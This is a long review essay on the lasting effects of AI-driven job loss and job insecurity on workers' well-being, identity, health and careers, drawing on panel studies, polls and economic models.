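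Loss of income and loss of identity are hard to separate here too. Just over half of the translators had seen lower rates, tighter deadlines and less work. One company had closed its translation department, and a state-owned enterprise had given its translators secretarial duties. A man who adapts video games for new markets found that someone had credited his creative work to AI. In Akerlof and Kranton's terms, other people's actions had damaged his identity, although the quality of his work had not declined.

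Mao and Zheng also surveyed 268 translators and found that job dissatisfaction was highest at moderate levels of AI use. They take this to mean that using AI makes the work less satisfying at first, and that translators come to value it as they use it more. But they questioned each person only once, so the heavy users may be people who never minded AI, and translators who minded it a great deal may have stopped using it or left the trade. The analysis also left out 84 people who did not use AI, and these may include some of those who felt most threatened. The researchers say that their design can't establish causes.

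*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 professional writers on how far they saw AI as a rival and how far as a collaborator. Those who saw it mainly as a rival did more to keep up their skills, but were less satisfied with their jobs and under more strain. Those who saw it mainly as a collaborator were more productive and more satisfied, but had habits that tend to let skills decay. Writers who saw it as both kept up their skills and their productivity, though they were less satisfied than the pure collaborators. If these patterns hold over time, a writer could adapt to AI and be satisfied at work while losing the craft. Whether that counts as harm depends on whether one thinks a skill matters apart from its owner's satisfaction.

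### Whether people rebuild an identity

Many people expect the loss to be temporary because workers find a new way to think of themselves. The best evidence for this comes from *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one of the few studies to follow the same people over time. It surveyed and interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters, 11 professionals and 6 hobbyists, every year from 2021 to 2025.

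The painters rated how positive they felt about using AI in creative work from 0 to 10. The average fell from 2.2 in 2021 to 1.2 in 2022, when AI images spread across the forums they used and one painter called the results "visual gibberish". It then rose to 5.1 in 2023 and 8.1 in 2024, and was 7.6 in 2025. Their worry that AI would make everyone's art look the same fell from 7.4 in 2022 to 2.6 in 2024. But their belief that someone must settle who owns AI-generated works rose from 7.8 to 9.6. In the interviews, many said they had reluctantly taken up the tools because other painters had, and later rethought what their own contribution was.

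This looks like adaptation, but other things could produce the same numbers. The tools improved a lot between 2022 and 2024, so the painters may have changed their minds about AI rather than about themselves. Four of the 17 dropped out, three of them professionals, and a painter whom AI had driven out of the trade would have had little reason to stay in the study. Above all, the questions were about AI, not the painters' lives, and someone can rate a tool at 8 because they can't earn a living without it. Meng and colleagues cite interviews in which artists said they had taken up AI to survive in a harder market.

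People probably rebuild their identity more easily when they can take up a new role that others accept. Akerlof and Kranton consider the choice of an identity perhaps the most important economic decision a person makes, and stress that society closes some choices to some people. The unemployed Germans who retired became pensioners, a role everyone around them recognised, and their satisfaction had risen by the next interview. A 45-year-old translator has to invent a new role and persuade her clients to accept it. One man in Mao and Zheng's interviews came to see himself as a linguist who specialises in finance, which he could do because he worked for a company and knew the field. Beginners have less to build on, and the beginners among the translators described themselves most bleakly.

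On this evidence, most people who keep paid work and some control over it seem to find an acceptable way to describe what they do. A minority, about a quarter in the translator interviews, do not, and nobody knows whether they will still feel that way in ten years. The German evidence suggests that lasting harm is more likely among people who did not choose to stop and have no recognised role to move into. To detect it, a panel study would have to ask the same people every year how satisfied they are with their lives and which parts of their work they still do themselves. Existing panels record people's occupations, and might still list Ines as a translator even if her work has changed.

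## Job insecurity

Suppose the insurer kept one claims handler, Nadia, for the cases its AI system can't settle. Her title and salary haven't changed, but she expects a better system to take her job eventually. Counts of displaced workers wouldn't include her. AI will probably make many more people feel insecure in their jobs than it puts out of work.

### The risk and the fear

Job insecurity is an employed person's expectation that they may lose their job. It can differ a lot from the measured risk, the share of workers in similar jobs who go on to lose them. *Short- and long-term health effects of job insecurity* (Mikucka, Arránz Becker and Wolf, 2025) cites a study of Germans aged 27 to 30 in which 65% of those on fixed-term contracts worried about their job security, as did 47% of those on permanent contracts, whom German employers can't easily dismiss.

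Fear of being replaced by technology has also been a poor predictor of what happens to workers. In 2018 Finland's statistics office asked employees whether technology might replace their work, and about 8% said yes. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) followed the respondents through official records until 2023. Those who had said yes were no more likely than similar workers to change occupation, return to education or lose their jobs, except that unemployment differed in 2020, during the pandemic. Only about 300 people had said yes, so the study could have missed a modest difference. The fear could also still prove right, since most of the progress in AI came later.

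Workers can suffer years of worry about a dismissal that never comes. Those who feel safe in a job that is about to disappear avoid this worry, but may not save or look for other work in time.

Psychologists distinguish quantitative insecurity, the fear of losing a job, from qualitative insecurity, the fear of losing what makes the job good. Nadia may be fairly sure that the insurer will keep her but still dread a job spent approving the system's decisions. *On the Reciprocal Relationship between Quantitative and Qualitative Job Insecurity and Outcomes* (Nawrocka, De Witte and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier surveys suggested quantitative insecurity harms people entirely by increasing qualitative insecurity. The paper's own study, which questioned people more than once, supports this and finds that qualitative insecurity also increases quantitative insecurity. Most panel studies measure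 only quantitative insecurity, so they may miss people who expect to keep their job but fear it will get worse.

### Using staff cuts to isolate the fear

Cause and effect are as hard to separate for job insecurity as for unemployment, because becoming depressed could make a safe job feel unsafe. Researchers therefore need a cause of job insecurity that doesn't depend on workers' mental health.

In *Workforce reduction, subjective job insecurity, and mental health* (2017), Reichert and Tauchmann studied how staff cuts affected private-sector employees in the German panel who still had their jobs. The cuts made these workers more afraid of unemployment, and their mental health got worse. Since they had not been dismissed, the harm can't have come from losing a job.

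Economists call this method instrumental variables. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cuts raise the share of worried workers by 20 percentage points and lower average mental health by 0.4 points on some scale. If the cuts affect mental health only through worry, becoming worried must lower mental health by 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 points.

That condition is the method's weak point, because the remaining staff often have to do the work of those who left, and they have lost colleagues they liked. The method counts any resulting harm as harm from fear, so it probably overstates the harm that fear alone causes. Still, staff cuts, like plant closures, give much better evidence than a simple correlation.

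### Whether people get used to it

Mikucka and colleagues used the German panel from 2002 to 2020 to test what happens when insecurity goes on for years. They followed 12,624 people of working age, each for at least nine years, and scored mental and physical health from 0 to 100. They counted people as insecure if they were "somewhat" or "very" concerned about their job security. Without the control variables, their equation is:

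Hᵢₜ = fᵢ + β₁·Iᵢₜ + β₂·Nᵢₜ + β₃·Nᵢₜ² + eᵢₜ

H is health, f is the personal baseline, I equals 1 if the person is insecure now, and N is the number of yearly interviews, up to and including the current one, at which they were insecure. If people got used to insecurity, the harm would shrink as N grew. For mental health, β₁ was −1.92, β₂ was −0.39 and β₃ was about +0.02, so the harm grew, but by less each time. The table gives the shortfall these estimates imply relative to someone who has always felt secure.

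| Years of insecurity so far | Shortfall while still insecure | Shortfall after feeling secure again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |

When people stopped worrying about losing their jobs, their health improved at once but did not fully recover. The remaining harm to mental health was equivalent to about four extra years of ageing after four years of insecurity, and six or seven after fourteen. Physical health followed the same pattern, and the harm was larger among people with less education.

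These effects are modest. The initial drop of 1.92 points is about 0.13 standard deviations, and unemployment did roughly twice as much harm. But four fifths of the people in the study were insecure at some point, and half of them at four or more interviews.

The estimates have two weaknesses. People whose health is declining for other reasons may start to worry about work, and would then accumulate years of insecurity as their health got worse. The equation also assumes that a past year of worry does the same harm to people who are still worried as to people who now feel safe, so it can't fully separate a failure to adapt to ongoing insecurity from harm that lasts after the insecurity ends.

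In another German cohort, the harm seemed to fade eventually. *The impact of job insecurity on long-term self-rated health* found that people who had felt insecure in their jobs were still more likely to rate their health as poor about 14 years later, after allowing for their health at the start. The link was weaker after 19 and 24 years. It was clear only for people who had frequently felt insecure, whose odds of poor health were 1.6 times as high. For those who had sometimes felt insecure, the difference could have been due to chance.

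### German workers in AI-exposed occupations

None of this evidence is specific to AI. The main panel evidence on AI comes from Giuntella, König and Stella (2023), *Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Well-Being*. They used the German panel from 2000 to 2020, with about 16,000 people who had entered the labour market before 2000. In 2020 the survey asked employees how often they used systems that automatically process language, images, text or other information. They classed an occupation as exposed if the share of its workers who used such systems at least weekly was higher than in the median occupation. They assigned people to the first occupation the survey had recorded for them, so that nobody could leave the exposed group by changing jobs.

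They then compared how each group's answers changed after 2015, when German firms began to adopt AI in larger numbers. If exposed workers' average satisfaction fell by 0.10 points and other workers' by 0.03, for example, the estimated effect would be the difference, 0.07 points. This method assumes that the two groups' answers would otherwise have changed in parallel, as they did before 2010.

After 2015, exposed workers' life satisfaction fell by 0.04 standard deviations relative to other workers, and their job satisfaction by 0.05. They were 14% more likely to be very concerned about job security and 17% more likely to be very concerned about their finances. The researchers found no effect on mental health, anxiety or depression. Satisfaction fell mainly among workers with a medium level of education.

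On the 0-to-10 scale, 0.04 standard deviations is about 0.07 points. A hundred exposed workers would together lose about 7 points, roughly as much as seven unemployed German men, so a small effect on people who keep their jobs could matter.

AI probably did not cause the whole effect. About 2% of German firms used AI before 2016 and 6% in 2019, but 62% of the workers in the study count as exposed. Large firms adopt AI sooner, so the share of workers in contact with it was higher than the share of firms using it, but many exposed workers probably had little contact with it. Anything else that made office work less pleasant or less secure after 2015 would produce the same result.

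The result also depends on the measure of exposure. *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (2025), the journal version of the study, rates occupations mainly by whether AI could do their tasks and finds no sizeable harm to well-being or mental health. The small fall in satisfaction appeared only with workers' own reports of exposure. At most, these data support a slight loss of satisfaction among middle-aged and older workers, from AI much weaker than today's.

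### After ChatGPT

There is less evidence from after 2022. Besides following the workers interviewed in 2018, Bryson and colleagues used a separate 2023 Finnish survey of 5,742 employees. In it, 7.8% thought technology might replace their work, almost the same as the 7.9% five years earlier. The two surveys questioned different people, the first face to face and the second online, so the comparison could hide some change. The 2023 share was much higher where AI was in use, at 15.5% among people who used it in their jobs and 13.0% among those whose colleagues did, compared with 5.4% where nobody did.

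People who felt threatened were less satisfied with their jobs, whether or not their workplace used AI. AI use itself had no clear link with job satisfaction once the researchers allowed for occupation, education and other differences. People who used AI were somewhat more absorbed in their work. But these well-being results come from one survey, so they can't show whether anyone's satisfaction changed. Only 9% of respondents used AI at work.

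*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* reports a similarly weak result from a survey of more than 8,000 employees across the European Union. Employees with more exposure to AI and automated management at work had slightly lower financial security and life satisfaction. The data did not support the researchers' expectation that exposure would make people feel threatened and that this threat would lower their well-being. This result also comes from a single survey.

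Bryson and colleagues suggest that Finland's strong safety net may have kept fear low. If so, the Finnish results may not apply to the United States, where fear has risen quickly.

### What the polls measure

Polls often find that about 70% of Americans expect AI to reduce jobs in the country, but far fewer workers fear for their own jobs. In March 2026, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a similar share for jobs over the next twenty years. In September, 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, according to a Gallup poll reported in Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026). That is a new high, according to dpa-AFX's *More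 U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* (2026).

| Poll | What people expect or fear | Share in 2026 | Earlier share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March | AI will mean fewer job opportunities | 70% of adults | 56% (April 2025) |
| Pew Research Center, June | AI will mean fewer US jobs over 20 years | 71% of adults | 64% (2024) |
| Quinnipiac University, March | AI may make their own job obsolete | 30% of employed adults | 21% (April 2025) |
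| Saad, September | Technology could make their own job obsolete | 27% of workers | 20% (a year earlier) |

The panel studies of insecurity asked people about their own jobs, so their results can apply only to the smaller group who worry about losing theirs. An electrician may expect AI to eliminate millions of office jobs and not worry about losing work. The 30% in the Quinnipiac poll consisted of 10% who were very concerned and 20% who were somewhat concerned. Fear that a job may become obsolete one day is also milder than expecting to lose it soon.

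Fear of job loss is much more common than reported job loss, which was about 3% in the YouGov survey described earlier. But Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) explains that the survey covered only people employed at the time, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another.

### A threat with no date

People probably adapt less to a threat than to a loss. They adapt to lower pay partly because the new salary becomes their standard, but Nadia's daily circumstances haven't changed, so she has no new standard to get used to. She also can't plan as Ruth can, because Ruth knows she needs another job and Nadia doesn't know whether to retrain, move or stay where she is. Hetschko and colleagues argued that unemployment is harder to get used to than widowhood because it may still end, and a threat is also unresolved.

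The German health data partly support this argument. Insecure people did not return to their baseline, and their health improved as soon as they felt safe. But about a fifth of the initial drop in mental health remained after a single year of insecurity had ended, which would not happen if uncertainty caused all the harm.

The data do not show that fearing job loss is worse than losing a job. A review by Kim and von dem Knesebeck found insecurity about as harmful to health as unemployment, but in the larger German panel unemployment did about twice as much harm. Knabe and Rätzel's comparison of worried employees with confident jobseekers suggests that workers' prospects can matter more than whether they have a job.

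Mikucka and colleagues also suggest that people become less sensitive to repeated insecurity but not to repeated unemployment, which would be the opposite of what the argument implies. Their estimates don't establish this difference. For mental health, the estimate of how far the harm levels off is 0.02 for both insecurity and unemployment. It is statistically significant only for insecurity, which is far more common in the data, so its effect can be estimated more precisely.

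The threat of job loss can still do more total harm than job loss itself because it can last much longer. By the German estimates, a worker who is insecure for fourteen straight years loses roughly four times as much mental health over that period as one who is unemployed for one year and secure for the other thirteen. Nadia could be insecure for that long without ever losing her job.

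## Careers that start late

Nadia has a job she could lose, but Jonas, who is also invented, does not. He has just finished college and would have joined the insurer as a claims trainee if it still hired them. A panel study can't show when someone lost a job they were never offered, so economists compare people who left education in different years or places. If those who finished in a recession earn less for years than similar people who finished in better times, the bad start is probably the reason. All of this research is about recessions, not AI.

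A bad start to a career could matter a great deal because pay grows fastest in the early years. Von Wachter (2020), in *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults*, reports that hourly pay rises by about 60% on average over the first ten years of work. Yearly earnings roughly double because people also work more, and the average person has seven employers in that time. Pay growth and job changes then slow considerably.

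### How much pay a bad start costs

In slightly simpler notation, the usual equation is:

yᵢₛₜ = a + gₙ + bₙ·Uᵢ + hₜ + kₛ + eᵢₛₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the earnings of person i in state s and year t, n is the number of years since that person left education, and U is the unemployment rate in their state in the year they left. The terms gₙ, hₜ and kₛ account for the normal growth of pay with experience, national conditions in year t and permanent features of the state. The coefficient bₙ measures the effect of that initial unemployment rate on earnings n years later. If b₁ is −0.04 and b₁₀ is −0.01, one extra percentage point of unemployment at the start lowers earnings by about 4% in the first year and 1% in the tenth.

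The best-known study of graduating into a bad economy, Kahn's *The long-term labor market consequences of graduating from college* (2010), followed white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989. Because students may stay in college until the economy improves, Kahn also used each man's birth year to predict the conditions he would have faced at graduation. The men who graduated in bad years worked as much as the others but in lower-level occupations, and their wages stayed lower throughout the study's two decades. In the working paper, as reported in Yale Alumni Magazine's *When the bad times roll*, each extra percentage point of national unemployment lowered first-year wages by 6% to 8%, and recession graduates still earned 2.5% less after fifteen years.

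In 2012, Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz found smaller losses among Canadian graduates. A three-point rise in unemployment, typical of a recession, cost them about 6% of their earnings at first, and the loss faded over about ten years.

Both studies cover only college graduates, but Schwandt and von Wachter (2018), in *Unlucky Cohorts*, examined everyone who entered the American labour market between 1976 and 2015. Their surveys don't record when or where people first looked for work. As a check, they assigned each person the unemployment rate that a typical person born in the same state and year would have faced, based on the usual ages for leaving education and the usual moves between states. People can't change that rate by delaying graduation or moving, and the results were much the same. A three-point rise in the unemployment rate lowered earnings by about 11% at first and 2.6% after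 ten years, for a total loss of about 60% of one year's pay. The true loss is probably larger, because the estimate leaves out people who earned nothing.

Pavlova (2026), in *Graduates in a Cycle*, argues that much of the lasting harm comes from who enrols in college during a recession. When jobs are scarce, more 18-year-olds enrol, and the extra students tend to have lower test scores and less educated mothers. Pavlova therefore split American graduates by whether unemployment was high or low when they enrolled.

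| Study | People | First-year loss per extra point of unemployment | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn | White male US graduates, 1979–89 | 6% to 8% | Still 2.5% lower after 15 years |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Canadian graduates | About 2% | About 10 years |
| Schwandt and von Wachter | All US entrants, 1976–2015 | About 4% | Just over 10 years |
| Pavlova | US graduates who enrolled when unemployment was low | 1.7% | Under 3 years |
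| Pavlova | US graduates who enrolled when unemployment was high | 2.8% | Over 10 years |

Kahn's figure is the highest, probably in part because it comes from one very deep recession and from comparing whole years, which also captures anything else that set the graduates of 1982 apart. If Pavlova is right, a typical graduate recovers quickly from a bad start and the lasting loss falls on people who were already at a disadvantage. The other studies also find that such people lose most, so I trust that pattern more than any single number in the table.

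### Who catches up

The Canadian graduates who started work in a recession caught up in two stages. They began at employers that paid less on average, and for about five years they changed jobs more often than graduates who started in better times, until their employers paid about as well. After that they mostly stayed at the same firm, where their pay kept recovering. Oreopoulos and colleagues explain this by a temporary shortage of jobs at high-paying firms, which means graduates reach those firms later and only then start building the skills that the firm rewards. They also assume that changing jobs gets harder with time, perhaps because people marry, have children and buy homes.

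Among graduates who started work in a recession, those whose college, subject and degree predicted high earnings lost pay only briefly, while some with the lowest predicted earnings never caught up. Von Wachter estimates that starting work in a recession that raises unemployment by five percentage points costs college graduates about 5% of their earnings over the first ten years, the average entrant 9% and the least educated 13%. Moving to another region speeds up recovery for graduates but not for people with less education. Young people with little work history rarely qualify for unemployment benefits. Schwandt and von Wachter found that food assistance made up part of the loss, but that poverty stayed higher for up to six years among people who had not gone beyond high school.

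Some highly educated people don't catch up either, at least not in the career they wanted. Oyer found that Stanford business graduates who finished in a bad year were much less likely ever to work in investment banking, and that economists who finished their doctorates in a bad year were less likely to get academic jobs. In Japan, most graduates get permanent jobs through career fairs at the end of university. Kondo found that those who miss out can't go back to the fair the next year and often spend a long time in unstable or part-time work. If employers hire only beginners fresh from education, or only people with experience, Jonas can't start his career later.

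### The gap that opens again in middle age

People who start work in a recession may catch up in earnings only temporarily. Schwandt and von Wachter (2020), in *Socio-Economic Decline and Death*, followed Americans born between 1960 and 1967, who left education before, during or after the deep recession of the early 1980s. Those who started when unemployment was high caught up within about ten years, but a gap reappeared 15 to 20 years after they started and stayed at around 1% of earnings for each extra percentage point of unemployment at the start of their careers. One possible reason is that they reached good jobs later, so they had fewer years with their employer, which left them more exposed to staff cuts and gave them less time to earn promotion. By middle age they were also less likely to be married, more likely to be divorced and more likely to have no children living with them.

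People who started work when unemployment was high also died at higher rates from their late thirties, and the gap grew until about age 50, when the data end. At 49, each extra percentage point of unemployment when they started work was associated with about one more death a year per 10,000 people, compared with a normal rate of about 31 at ages 46 to 49. Heart disease, liver disease, lung cancer and drug overdoses account for much of the increase, which suggests that smoking, drinking and drug use contributed. Suicides did not increase, although they did among the Danish workers displaced by plant closures.

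Schwandt and von Wachter estimate that people who started work in the 1982 recession, when unemployment rose by 3.9 percentage points, lost six to nine months of life expectancy. Almost all of that loss is extrapolated, and it would be only 0.6 months if the extra deaths had stopped at age 49. The larger figures depend on the mortality gap continuing to widen at the same pace, or on mortality staying 2% higher per point of unemployment for life. Either is plausible, since the gap had grown for a decade, but these people are only now in their late fifties and sixties.

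### Early unemployment and later well-being

Lower pay probably explains little of any lasting fall in life satisfaction. Based on Di Tella and colleagues' estimates for Germany, an 11% lower income reduces it by about 0.03 points. Jonas also has no previous salary he is used to. Long unemployment at 22 could do much more harm, but few studies measure its effect on life satisfaction decades later.

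The evidence on health and self-esteem is mixed. Von Wachter cites a study by Maclean and Hill in which people who left school in a downturn had lower self-esteem, and the difference grew with age. An earlier study by Maclean found worse physical health at 40 among men but better mental health among women. Mlynek, Mühlböck and Steiber (2025), in *Out of Work, Out of Spirit?*, cite two studies that link unemployment in adolescence to worse mental health long afterwards, though young people who were already struggling are also more likely to be unemployed.

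The evidence is mixed on whether unemployment makes young people lose interest in work. Mlynek and colleagues interviewed people aged 18 to 28 in Vienna just after they had registered as unemployed, and 625 of them again a year later. The longer people had been unemployed, the more they had come to value interesting work relative to pay and security, especially if they had since found a better job than their last one. This fits Jahoda's theory that people notice what work gives them besides pay when they lack it. However, only about half of the original group took part in the second interview. Studies that follow young people for four to fourteen years tend to find that unemployment is associated with less interest in work, though other events in those years could explain it.

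### When the junior jobs don't come back

People who graduate in a recession recover because, when it ends, high-paying firms start hiring again and those who began in worse jobs move to them. If AI does the work that trainees used to do, the insurer has no reason to hire trainees again when the economy improves. Jonas would have to get a claims job later without the experience that the remaining jobs require.

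It therefore matters whether the harm comes from the first year alone or from the years after it. Schwandt and von Wachter found that it comes mainly from the start, since their results hardly changed when they accounted for later unemployment. But Pavlova found that unemployment in the year of graduation no longer had a detectable effect after controlling for average unemployment in the next two years. If Schwandt and von Wachter are right, Jonas faces roughly what a recession graduate faced, but if Pavlova is right, a ten-year shortage of junior jobs could hurt him far more than any recession in these studies.

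Researchers could also become unable to measure the harm, because they compare the careers of people who had a bad start with those of people who started in better years. If insurers never train claims handlers again, after twenty years nobody of working age will have had the better start, and the comparison will show no gap.

But recessions reduce hiring almost everywhere, whereas AI has so far reduced young people's employment in some occupations, and their employment in others has grown. So Jonas may have alternatives that the graduates of 1982 lacked.

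### A model of automated junior jobs

*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models what happens to later generations when AI takes over junior work. In the model, people work for two periods, first when young and then when old. They choose between a career in which only former juniors can become seniors and an occupation that pays the same at any age. AI can do junior tasks exactly as well as people, at a fixed cost, but can't do senior tasks. Everyone can find work at the going wage, borrow freely and foresee their pay.

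In an invented example whose figures fit the model's equations, juniors earn 30,000 a year and seniors 60,000. An AI system then becomes available that does a junior's work for 27,000.

1. No employer will now pay a junior more than 27,000, so junior pay falls to that level.
2. Employers compete for the seniors who direct the cheaper work, and senior pay rises to about 63,200. Average pay over a whole career hardly changes, from 45,000 to 45,100.
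3. Young people care more about money now than in twenty years. If they count senior pay at half its value, the career was worth 30,000 + 30,000 = 60,000 and is now worth 27,000 + 31,600 = 58,600.
4. An occupation that pays 40,000 at any age is worth 40,000 + 20,000 = 60,000. Someone who was undecided before now chooses it.
5. That person earns 40,000 a year on average instead of 45,100. In the model pay equals what a worker adds to output, so the economy loses about 5,000 a year for each person who switches and gains about 100 for each who stays.

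When AI is only slightly cheaper than juniors, the loss from the people who switch outweighs the gain, and output ends up lower than it was without AI. Output rises at first because the economy still has all the seniors who trained before AI, then falls as they retire and fewer trained people replace them. These seniors gain because they receive the higher senior pay and never had to live on the lower junior pay. People who choose the career later are worse off than their predecessors. Asriyan and colleagues also prove that any policy that prevents this would make some people worse off, including today's seniors.

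The result reverses if AI is much cheaper than juniors, because the savings then outweigh the loss of experience. It also reverses if AI takes over senior tasks instead, because junior pay then rises relative to senior pay and more young people enter. AI can already do some of what experienced staff do, so the model's assumption that AI won't take over senior tasks may be its weakest today.

Asriyan and colleagues tested the model on robots. Among American industries with similar overall exposure to robots, employment fell about 10% more for each standard deviation increase in how concentrated the robots' tasks were among younger workers. The workforce in those industries also grew older, and pay rose faster with experience. They estimate that robots that cut costs by 30% raised output across the economy by 2.6%, and that the gain would have been 3.5% if automating junior work had not put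 people off by lowering starting pay.

The early evidence on AI only partly fits the model. Employment of young people in exposed occupations has fallen, but their base pay has hardly changed, whereas in the model they leave because junior pay falls. Jonas would accept 27,000, but nobody offers him a job at any wage. Other models that Asriyan and colleagues review seem to fit better. In those by Garicano and Rayo, by Ide, and by Afrouzi and colleagues, too few people learn a skill because employers and workers can't make arrangements that reward its full value to society.

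### Why young people may lose less

Jonas has several advantages over Ruth. He has no experience that AI can make worthless, and he has not yet built his identity around claims. Displaced workers under 35 have also gone back to work sooner than older ones. Von Wachter and Bender found that apprentices in Germany whose training firms did not keep them on earned substantially less at first but had caught up after about five years. AT&T's automatic switchboards also hurt the operators already in the job more than the young women who came after them.

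Young people can also change direction before they start work. Pavlova cites research on how unemployment affects both the decision to go to college and the choice of subject. Subject matters a good deal, since von Wachter reports that graduates in high-paying subjects have typically lost much less in recessions. That protection may be weaker against AI, because many of the occupations it affects most are ones that well-paid subjects lead to. Even before AI, graduates were becoming more vulnerable. Altonji, Kahn and Speer found that the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09 hurt new graduates more than earlier recessions had, according to Equitable Growth's *Are the advantages of a college degree declining?*

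Switching subjects also takes time that recession graduates didn't have to spend. A student who switches in 2026 will look for a first job around 2030, and has to guess now which junior jobs employers will still offer then. People who have already graduated have to pay for a second course to switch, which those from poorer families are less likely to be able to afford.

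## Which AI-driven losses are likely to last

Graduates who started work in past recessions caught up once employers began hiring again, but the trainee jobs Jonas wants may never return. People who expect AI to leave lasting harm usually have differences like this in mind. Their argument has three premises:

1. Losses last when people stay out of work, lose work repeatedly, fall into poverty, drop in rank or miss the start of a career.
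2. AI puts more people into those conditions than ordinary layoffs do.
3. What researchers found about earlier losses also holds for losses from AI.

There is good evidence that most of these conditions make a loss last. The evidence that AI makes these conditions more common is recent and nearly all from the United States. Too few people lost work to AI long enough ago for anyone to check directly whether the older findings apply to them.

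### Which conditions make a loss last

In the panel studies, people who stayed unemployed or poor mostly remained less satisfied for as long as that lasted. Germans who had gone back to work were still less satisfied years later, and repeated unemployment explained the difference. The evidence that people don't get used to lower rank is modest. Researchers disagree about whether a bad first year damages a career by itself or only through the bad years that follow it.

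Pay data strengthen the case that a fall in occupational rank does lasting harm. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites a study by Neffke and colleagues of displaced workers who changed occupation. Within seven years, those who moved to jobs that demanded more skill were earning what they would have earned if they had not been displaced. Those who moved to less demanding jobs never caught up.

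Joblessness does lasting harm mainly to people who didn't choose it, according to Chan and colleagues. In one study they review, about 70% of retirees felt much the same after they stopped working, about 25% felt worse and then recovered, and about 5% felt better. No group felt permanently worse, though the study covered only people who lived at least eight years into retirement. But 20% to 30% of retirees feel they were forced out, and their well-being falls much as it does in unemployment. Mothers at home who wanted a job were worse off than other mothers at home, and also worse off than mothers who worked only for the money and would rather have been at home.

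These comparisons probably overstate the effect of choice somewhat, because people who are miserable in retirement may be more inclined to remember it as forced. Adjusting for health and income doesn't remove that bias. Still, few of the people AI puts out of work are likely to have wanted to stop working. In American and Swedish studies of lottery winners, 85% to 89% kept working after winning.

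### Jobs that pause and jobs that disappear

In an ordinary downturn, employers cut staff and later hire for similar jobs. If AI eliminates an occupation, its workers have to find a different kind of work, which takes longer.

Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that US unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations are not losing jobs any faster than before, but they are taking longer to find new ones. Ahn and Carollo (2026) found the same thing in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, which combines the government's household survey with job advertisements. Vacancies per jobseeker have roughly returned to their pre-pandemic level for the least exposed workers, but not for those in occupations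 and industries where AI matters most. Those workers still have lower unemployment than others because they seldom lose their jobs.

Ahn and Carollo estimate that AI has raised the rate of unemployment that persists even in normal times by about 0.2 percentage points, with wide uncertainty. In a labour force of about 170 million, that is about 340,000 people. The number is small, but the panel studies give reason to worry about longer job searches.

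It is harder to tell whether the missing jobs are gone for good. Ahn and Carollo see signs that highly exposed workers have recently begun to find jobs faster again, and suggest that employers may have held back because they were unsure what AI could do. If so, employers only delayed some of this hiring. If AI now does the work, hiring should stay low even after that uncertainty passes. Another year or two of data should help distinguish these explanations.

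A worker who loses a job to AI may find a new one that is also exposed to AI. Nobody has measured how often people lose a second job this way, and the closest evidence comes from workers displaced by earlier technologies. Fortune (2026) reports that, in Goldman Sachs's data, these workers were more likely than other displaced workers to become unemployed again, and a recession widened that gap by about 5 percentage points.

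### When change outruns retraining

Change can also come faster than displaced workers can find a way back into work. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models this as a queue. Let U be the share of the workforce that is displaced and looking for a way back, and Z the largest share that training places, job counsellors and employers can absorb in a year. The rate at which each person in the queue gets through is:

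r = Z·(1 − e^(−ρU/Z)) / U

Here ρ is the rate at which people get through when there is no queue. It is 1.26 a year, estimated from records of a federal training programme, so the average time is about nine and a half months. Suppose Z is 2.6% of the workforce. If 1% of the workforce is waiting, the average wait is about a year. If 5% is waiting, it is just over two years, because five times as many people are waiting but only about 2.4 times as many get through each year.

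While they wait, people can give up and claim disability benefits or retire early, and more of them do so when the queue is longer. Fast AI adoption also sends many retrained people into the same occupations at once, which lowers pay there and makes waiting even less attractive.

Levy Yeyati compares two scenarios in which AI eventually takes over 35% of work. In both, AI has taken over a tenth of that total at the start. It reaches 90% of the total after 14.6 years in the slow scenario and 4.4 years in the fast one. Both displace about 31.5% of the workforce, but 8.0% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good in the slow scenario, compared with 26.0% in the fast one. These are 2.5% and 8.2% of all workers. If the economy can absorb only half as many people a year, the shares of displaced workers who leave for good rise to 24.4% and 45.3%.

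Each worker displaced at the peak of the slow transition also delays everyone behind them in the queue. This delay costs those people the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, slightly more than the 1.22 years that the worker's own transition costs. An employer deciding when to automate has no reason to count the cost to others.

These numbers come from a model, and its most important input is unknown. Levy Yeyati did not estimate Z but tried a range of values, and set the 8.0% to match a 2024 survey of displaced workers. The 35% is also an assumption, and changing it would change the result a good deal. The model does show that how much work AI eventually does is not enough to predict the harm, because two countries that end up equally automated could have very different numbers of people who never work again.

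### Who is placed to move

The burden also depends on which workers AI displaces. Manning and Aguirre scored 356 occupations, covering 95.9% of the American workforce, on how well their workers could cope with losing a job. The score combines workers' savings, how well their skills transfer to other jobs, local job density, and the share aged 55 or over. A score of 30 means the average worker in the occupation is better able to cope than 30% of American workers.

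| Occupation | Share of work exposed to AI | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web developers | 64% | 97 | 79,000 |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 54% | 30 | 229,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Insurance sales agents | 53% | 24 | 469,000 |
| General secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

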